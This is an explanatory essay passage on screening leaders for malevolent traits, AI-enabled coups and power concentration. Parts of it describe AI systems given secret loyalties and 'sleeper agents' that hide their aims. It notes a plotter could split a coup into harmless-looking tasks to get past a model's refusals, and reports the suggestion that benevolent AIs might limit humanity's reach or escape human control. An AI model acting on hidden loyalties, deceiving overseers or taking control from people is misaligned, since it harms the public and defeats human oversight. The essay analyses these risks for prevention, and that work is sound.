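Questionnaires work reasonably well in anonymous research, where people have little to gain by lying. They are nearly useless for choosing a president or chief executive, because a clever candidate can see which answers look bad, and the candidates it is most important to screen out are also the most willing to lie.

Reports from colleagues are harder to manipulate and draw on years of behaviour. One commenter on the EA Forum suggested that many people with psychopathic traits leave a trail of broken relationships and have to keep changing social circles. Clare Harris, Althaus's co-author, agreed that colleagues' reports could catch some of them, but expected this to work best for people who did not yet have much power. Colleagues of a powerful person may fear that he will identify and punish his critics. A charming candidate may also have devoted followers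 who give glowing reports.

Brain and body measures are meant to get around deception by recording reactions that are hard to control. Using scalp electrodes, psychologists have found weaker brain responses to fearful faces in people with high levels of "meanness", one part of psychopathy. Other researchers have measured how much the pupils of children aged four to seven widen at unpleasant pictures, and used the results to predict later behaviour problems. Harris described many of these effects as quite small. Two groups can differ on average while most of their members overlap, so an employer cannot learn much about one person from a small effect. She hopes that combining several measures with unrelated errors would work better.

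Researchers would also need examples of malevolent people to develop such a test. If they used diagnosed psychopaths, the test might detect the impulsive people who get caught and miss the careful ones.

In *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks* (2024), Jamie Harris nevertheless argued that imperfect screening is probably better than none. He suggested starting with organisations in effective altruism and small AI companies, then extending the tests to leading AI companies and politicians. The most serious objection to the hope for manipulation-proof measures came in a reply from William McAuliffe, who had tried to build better measures and wrote his doctorate on how people's wish to look good distorts personality tests. He said he had become much more pessimistic while doing that research. In his experience, measures that are harder to fake are also much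 noisier, so the fakeable ones often predict behaviour better despite their biases. He also disputed that psychologists had neglected the problem.

### A test on a thousand candidates

Even a good test would make mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply for powerful jobs and 2% of them are highly malevolent. The test catches 80% of the malevolent candidates and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

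| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly malevolent | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flagged candidates are malevolent, so about three in four are flagged wrongly. But only 4 of the 935 who pass are malevolent, so screening cuts the rate from 2% to about 0.4%. An employer with plenty of good applicants might accept these results, but the 49 people wrongly flagged would object, especially if the result became public.

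The benefit depends mostly on how many malevolent candidates the test catches. If they were good at hiding their traits and the test caught only 20% of them, 16 would pass, and the malevolent share of those who passed would fall only to 1.7%. The test would still wrongly flag 49 people. It might also do harm by making the 16 seem trustworthy.

How often a flag is correct depends on how common malevolence is among the applicants. If 100 of 1,000 applicants were malevolent and the test again caught 80% of them, it would flag 125 people, 80 of them correctly. Better evidence on how common dark traits are among would-be leaders would therefore help an employer decide how seriously to take a failed test.

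### Is screening fair, and who would control it?

Althaus and Baumann raise several objections themselves. Dark traits are partly genetic and hard to change, so a test might penalise people for their traits even if they have kept their callous impulses in check for decades. A government could also falsely brand its opponents as psychopaths, and greater public interest in malevolence could set off witch hunts.

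They reply by comparing screening to security clearances. To get a top-secret clearance, a person may have to let investigators interview former spouses, friends and neighbours and read psychiatric records, and sometimes has to take a lie-detector test. Hardly anyone would accept this for a routine job, but many people think it reasonable when a mistake could be disastrous. Officials already assess honesty, trustworthiness and other aspects of character in this process. An employer could also investigate flagged candidates further instead of rejecting them automatically, which would reduce the harm from false alarms.

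The comparison works well for senior staff, who have someone above them to order the check, but less well for a head of government. A compulsory test would give the officials who ran it a veto over the voters' choice, and a voluntary one would let the worst candidates refuse. In a dictatorship, the ruler would control the test. Screening is therefore most practical where institutions are already fairly healthy, and it might still help there by stopping a dangerous person before he could damage them.

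Organisations may not want to use screening either. *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn’t be made by dark personalities*, an article from the business school IMD, describes how narcissistic chief executives can attract talent and investment, and how a taste for big risks can help to sell an unproven technology. If such people do help companies to win, a company that excluded them might lose to one that didn't.

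### The heads of AI companies

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that the most advanced AI is concentrated in a few US companies, and that some of their leaders "have displayed erratic judgment or questionable character". The passage doesn't name anyone or attribute dark traits to them. In their 2024 essay, Althaus and his co-authors preferred to work from the rates of such traits in the population, partly because discussing particular people causes political and social problems. Psychiatrists in the United States also follow the Goldwater rule, which forbids them to give a professional opinion on a public figure they have not examined. None of the studies of executives or politicians assessed the heads of AI companies, so Althaus's worry about them is based on general reasoning and his reading of their public conduct.

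A board or an investor could act on that conduct without a diagnosis. Althaus and his co-authors suggest better background checks, prizes or legal funds for whistleblowers, and investigative journalism about anyone who seems likely to gain a great deal of power. These methods rely on what a person has done, which avoids some of the unfairness of judging people by their brains.

Someone must then be able to remove the person. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in late 2023. Altman returned after five days of public pressure from him and his supporters, and the directors who had led the move against him lost their seats, as Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report* recounts. Whether or not the board was right to fire him, its formal power to do so was not enough to make the dismissal last.

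Anthropic says that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than its investors, can elect a majority of the board, and that the trustees have no financial stake in the company. If the board wanted a character test for the chief executive, the trustees would have less financial reason than ordinary investors to ignore a bad result.

Screening also comes too late for many founders. An employer can test job applicants, but a founder usually starts the company before anyone thinks of testing its leader, and may have secured control by the time the company becomes powerful.

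## Is the danger concentrated power itself, or the character of whoever holds it?

Screening is meant to keep malevolent people away from power. Researchers who worry more about concentrated power want to make sure that nobody, good or bad, can use AI to escape everyone else's control. A less common view is that one secure ruler might be safer than many armed rivals.

### Ruling without other people's help

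Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because their soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check once it surpasses the best human experts at skills such as planning and weapons design. They describe three risk factors.

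One risk is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. A military might buy robot soldiers that obey the head of state even when his orders are illegal. He could ask for this without planning a coup, because a commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to want obedience, and the threat of war could lead the military to rush the purchase. Designers might also train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without deciding which comes first when they conflict. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so the military would not have to automate all its forces for a coup to be possible.

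Another risk factor is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to work for an institution but serves someone else. A chief executive who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI could order it to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems. That generation would pass the loyalty to its successors, and eventually to military AI. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their aims until they can act on them. Inspectors might miss a more sophisticated version if the company had much better AI than they did.

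The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design. Forethought expects rising costs and government centralisation to reduce the number of leading AI projects. Within each project, safety rules may keep the most dangerous capabilities from ordinary staff while the chief executive demands full access. A chief executive with that access could hack an army's robots or secretly build new ones.

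The three can work together. In an imaginary case set in 2030, Nathan Reeves runs a single US government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He then fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, so he makes all later systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. He need not be a sadist or a psychopath to do any of this, and he might have passed a personality test.

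Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider such a coup illegitimate whatever the new ruler does next. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that even a benevolent dictator would leave almost everyone without a say, and might make his own moral blind spots permanent. It asks readers to imagine that the Romans or the Victorians had been able to make theirs permanent. Power might also corrupt him, since a secure ruler loses nothing by breaking his promises.

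### Do the ruler's values matter more?

Althaus also wants to prevent AI-enabled coups, but he worries most about who would lead them. A reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argued that the real cause of atrocities is one side being much stronger than the other, citing the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism as the worst in history. A co-author replied that states of similar strength are more likely to fight costly wars. Wars between states and mass atrocities were unusually rare from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States dominated the world. On this view, whether dominance brings peace or genocide depends on whether it is held by a liberal democracy or by fanatics.

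The American example is weaker than it looks because US presidents in those years faced elections, courts and a free press. American power was concentrated internationally but divided at home. The period is therefore not evidence of how a well-meaning ruler would behave without those limits. The reader also pointed out that a ruler's values can change. Other people can make sure he stays benevolent only if they can still influence him against his will, which requires power of their own.

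The essay's figures on mass violence since 1800 fit both views. Totalitarian regimes account for 60% of the deaths, authoritarian regimes for 30% and democracies for less than 3%, so about 90% of the victims died under governments with few checks on their rulers. But almost 80% of the deaths caused by fanatics occurred under totalitarian regimes, which makes it hard to separate the effect of concentrated power from that of the character of those who held it.

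Althaus and his co-authors argue that totalitarian leaders were usually fanatics before they took power. Hitler set out his racial theories in *Mein Kampf* years before he ruled Germany, and Lenin was calling for a "war of extermination" in 1906. Such leaders wanted a totalitarian state because they could not accept equal rights for those they considered evil. This order of events supports Althaus's view of why these regimes arose, but it doesn't show that their leaders could have killed so many people if courts and parliaments had still been able to stop them.

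### Would a secure ruler grow kinder?

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a 2026 forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), defends a much more hopeful view of absolute power. It mainly argues that competition for power corrupts people, but that completely secure power would improve them.

No ruler in history has been completely secure. Many monarchs faced death or torture if they lost power, and their advisers had strong reasons to flatter them. Bad information also caused enormous suffering. Under Khrushchev, for example, a regional party chief promised to triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled later production. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and could get honest advice whenever he wanted it. He could also make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing himself.

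The post assumes that most people, including most powerful people, care at least a little about others. Over decades or centuries, a ruler would hear criticism, ask his AI whether the critics were right, and gradually improve his values. He would probably also prefer being a hero to a villain if both were equally easy. The post puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99% and the chance of a very bad one at 1–10%, but calls these uncertain guesses. Its main historical example is Russian serfdom, in which nobles supposedly exploited people for money and were rarely sadistic. This is weak evidence because the writer learned about the period entirely by asking AI models.

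One commenter objected that someone who hurts people for a small profit is already a bad person, and that taking away the profit doesn't make him good. The writer answered that most powerful people have more empathy than sadism, which should be enough once generosity costs almost nothing.

Althaus and the post both assume that advanced technology would remove most of the harm nobody wants. The post concludes that the ruler's remaining wishes would usually be mild, while Althaus concentrates on the exceptions. Security and honest advice would do little to change a sadist or a fanatic who endorsed his own values. 80,000 Hours likewise thinks that permanent security would remove the practical reasons for torturing dissidents, but not spite or fanatical belief.

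The post accepts much of this. It uses "purify" to mean making a person's values more coherent, which would be very bad if that person were cruel to begin with. It also accepts that competition for power favours somewhat worse people. The remaining disagreement is partly about how much weight to give a small chance of an extremely bad ruler.

### How a few rulers could cause most of the harm

Most fanatics who took power did so through violent coups or revolutions, as Lenin and Mao did. Fanatics are often willing to use terror, while a very kind person would be unlikely to attempt a coup and would probably be bad at it. But ordinary ambition can lead to a coup too. AI might let people seize power through manipulation, with very little bloodshed, which could tempt those who would never order soldiers to shoot.

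For this reason, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that malevolent people and fanatics may be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup. The difference would be much larger once they held power, because a malevolent fanatic with absolute power might cause orders of magnitude more suffering than a flawed but ordinary ruler.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 people could seize power with AI, that 5% of them are malevolent, and that each malevolent person is twice as likely to succeed as each of the others. One unit of harm is the damage that a non-malevolent person who seized power would do.

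| | Malevolent people | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Potential rulers | 50 | 950 |
| Chance that each one seizes power | 2% | 1% |
| Expected number of seizures | 1 | 9.5 |
| Expected harm if malevolent rule is 100 times as bad | 100 | 9.5 |
| Expected harm if malevolent rule is twice as bad | 2 | 9.5 |

Malevolent people carry out about one in ten of the seizures of power. They account for about 91% of the expected harm if their rule is 100 times as bad as other people's, but only about 17% if it is twice as bad. Their greater success in seizing power matters much less than how bad their rule is. If they were no more likely than anyone else to succeed, they would still account for 84% of the harm if their rule were 100 times as bad.

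Nobody has measured how much worse malevolent rule would be. It could plausibly be 100 or more times worse if one expects some rulers to use AI for endless torture, as in Althaus's worst scenarios. If the main danger is ordinary oppression and corruption, the multiple could be much lower, and concentrated power would be the bigger problem.

Preventing half of all seizures would halve the expected harm in both cases. Keeping out half the malevolent people would reduce it by about 46% in the first case but only 9% in the second, even if nobody else took their place. Measures against coups are therefore useful whichever side is right about character, and they don't require identifying malevolent people. This helps explain why Althaus, who worries mainly about values, recommends many of the same safeguards as people who worry mainly about power.

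### Guarding the chips and the models

Training advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which governments can track more easily than ideas. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* compares these chips to uranium. Controls on uranium slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and only nine states have them today. Compute governance could include export limits, action against smuggling and technology that verifies a chip's location. The essay also suggests keeping the most important data centres out of autocracies, whose governments could seize them.

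Chip controls alone are not enough. The Chinese company DeepSeek caught up with leading US reasoning models despite export limits, although comments by its founder suggest a chip shortage still held it back. Someone could also steal a finished model by copying its weights, the numbers that training produces, and would then need chips only to run it. The essay cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND that found AI companies unprepared for the most capable state hackers.

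Insiders are a danger too. Klaus Fuchs worked on the US atomic bomb during the Second World War and passed its design to the Soviet Union. Forethought wants AI companies to have security that works even against their own senior executives, who are in the best position to install secret loyalties. It also recommends that independent experts inspect models and their training data, and that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup.

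A powerful leader could cancel many of these protections while trying to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think some would be harder to remove, such as government oversight and contract terms that the technology enforces. They also hope that leaders who see no clear opportunity for a coup will never seriously consider one.

### What should an AI refuse to do?

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave. Forethought wants these rules to forbid helping with coups, and to require AI that does research to refuse to insert secret loyalties. Althaus and his co-authors support this, and want the rules to take priority over requests from company executives and government officials.

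At least one company has moved in this direction. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a section on avoiding problematic concentrations of power. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a 2026 essay by a writer affiliated with OpenAI and Harvard, calls the section thoughtful. But a rule in the public version of a model may not restrain insiders. In 2025, Forethought reported that employees of AI companies could use "helpful-only" models with few safety restrictions.

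*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* nevertheless argues that relying on a model's character to prevent a power grab is bound to fail. A human official can go home, read the news and realise what is happening, but a model in a secret facility may see only its own small task. The military will also probably want versions that rarely refuse orders. The writer doesn't want an "AI Snowden" that leaks secrets on its own judgement either, despite believing that Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance were good for civil liberties. The writer would rather have AI help people monitor the government. It can read more documents than any human inspector, and its operators could safely show it more secrets because they can erase its memory afterwards.

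Refusing to help with a coup takes much less independence than exposing one, so one can object to an AI Snowden and still accept the rules Forethought wants. The lack of information is a bigger problem for those rules, because a plotter could divide a coup into many tasks that each look harmless. A model might then carry out every task even if it would refuse the whole plan.

Althaus wants AI to have a good character, and not only so that it refuses bad orders. Its character would still matter if it escaped human control, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* illustrates this by contrasting "super-Buddhas" with "super-Stalins". The essay argues that removing books like *Mein Kampf* from the training data probably wouldn't produce a good character. An AI with no information about fanaticism would be worse at arguing against it. GPT-4, for example, has talked people out of conspiracy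 theories partly because it had detailed information about them. The essay suggests instead adding examples of compassion and humility to the data, and then training the model on good principles.

In 2020, Althaus and Baumann had already considered how an AI might acquire a bad character. In some proposed alignment methods, human overseers give feedback to guide AI systems as they become more capable. The overseer might be one person or a whole parliament, and Althaus and Baumann thought it extremely valuable to ensure that nobody in this role was malevolent. They also warned that, whoever the overseers were, training could strengthen a habit of making threats or deceiving others if AI agents competed with one another and such behavior helped them win. Dark traits may have survived in human evolution for a similar reason. Althaus and Baumann therefore recommended training environments that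 reward cooperation and trustworthiness.

An AI with firm values would be harder for a tyrant to misuse, but also harder for everyone else to correct. A note in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that wise and benevolent AIs might reasonably want to limit humanity's reach. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* rejects a future controlled by AI, even a comfortable one. If concentrated power is itself the danger, then replacing a human ruler with a kind AI would still leave that danger in place.

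### Restricting AI or sharing it

Keeping AI away from dangerous people concentrates it among those who still have it. Chip controls that hold back autocracies also increase the lead of a few US companies. One reader of Althaus's essay warned that if the United States won the race to superintelligence, it would by default stop being a liberal democracy, because a chief executive or a board would control the superintelligence. Secrecy that keeps out foreign spies can also hide what a company's leaders are doing. 80,000 Hours points out that more government oversight could prevent a company from seizing power while making it easier for officials to do so.

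Sharing powerful AI with everyone is also dangerous. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* compares such AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon, because its owner could use it to invent new weapons or build even better AI. Preventing this might require watching everyone all the time, and whoever ran the surveillance would have the concentrated power that sharing was supposed to prevent.

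How widely AI should be shared may depend on the capability. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* predicts that AI will help defenders more than attackers in computer security, which favours wide access, but makes this prediction less confidently for biological weapons. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best AI widely when this is safe, and otherwise giving access to several trusted groups, such as legislators and auditors.

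The danger also depends on whether those groups have to agree before they act. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of nine people has an independent 5% chance of being malevolent. If each of them can use a dangerous AI alone, the chance that at least one is malevolent is about 37%. If at least five must approve every important use, the chance that malevolent people form a majority is about 0.003%. Real committees are less safe, because members may choose people like themselves and a skilled manipulator can win over the rest. Still, requiring joint approval can reduce the danger from malevolent people, even though giving more people unrestricted access increases it.

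### Who decides which people are dangerous?

Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that people see malevolence more readily in their political opponents than on their own side. A leader could exploit this by claiming that he had to seize power before a malevolent rival did. 80,000 Hours warns that talk of power grabs could set off this kind of scramble for power. Althaus's argument about expected harm could make the problem worse, because almost any action seems justified against an opponent whose rule would be 100 times as bad.

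Althaus and his co-authors recognise some of this danger. They warn against trying to remove all power from fanatics at any cost, since that attitude could itself cause conflict. They also admit that effective altruism might become fanatical. These warnings are sensible, but a would-be dictator could ignore them and use the rest of the argument.

Indonesia shows what can happen when a government treats its opponents as a great evil. In 1965 and 1966, anti-communist purges there killed between 500,000 and one million people, with encouragement and intelligence support from the United States. General Suharto then ruled the country for about three decades. A Chinese-Indonesian doctoral student in sociology raised the killings in response to the essay, arguing that people who consider their own worldview rational and benevolent can also do terrible harm, so a study of dangerous ideologies should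 examine liberalism too.

One author agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility for the killings, but blamed fanatical anti-communism, which had divided the world into good and evil and justified any means. In this author's view, the United States had betrayed liberal principles, and those same principles give people reasons to condemn the killings. Another reader found this too convenient, since communists can say that Stalin betrayed communism. The author replied that the two cases differ because Leninism deliberately gives all power to one party, whereas US officials had to hide their Cold War operations from Congress and the public. Liberal democracies also have courts, elections and a free press that can expose and correct such crimes.

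This is a good reason to prefer liberal institutions, but it partly supports Althaus's opponents, because the defence depends on dividing power as well as on good values. The institutions also worked poorly for the victims. The United States declassified documents about the killings long after they happened, and Indonesians had no vote in American elections. A democracy with much better AI than any other country could be just as dangerous to people outside its borders.
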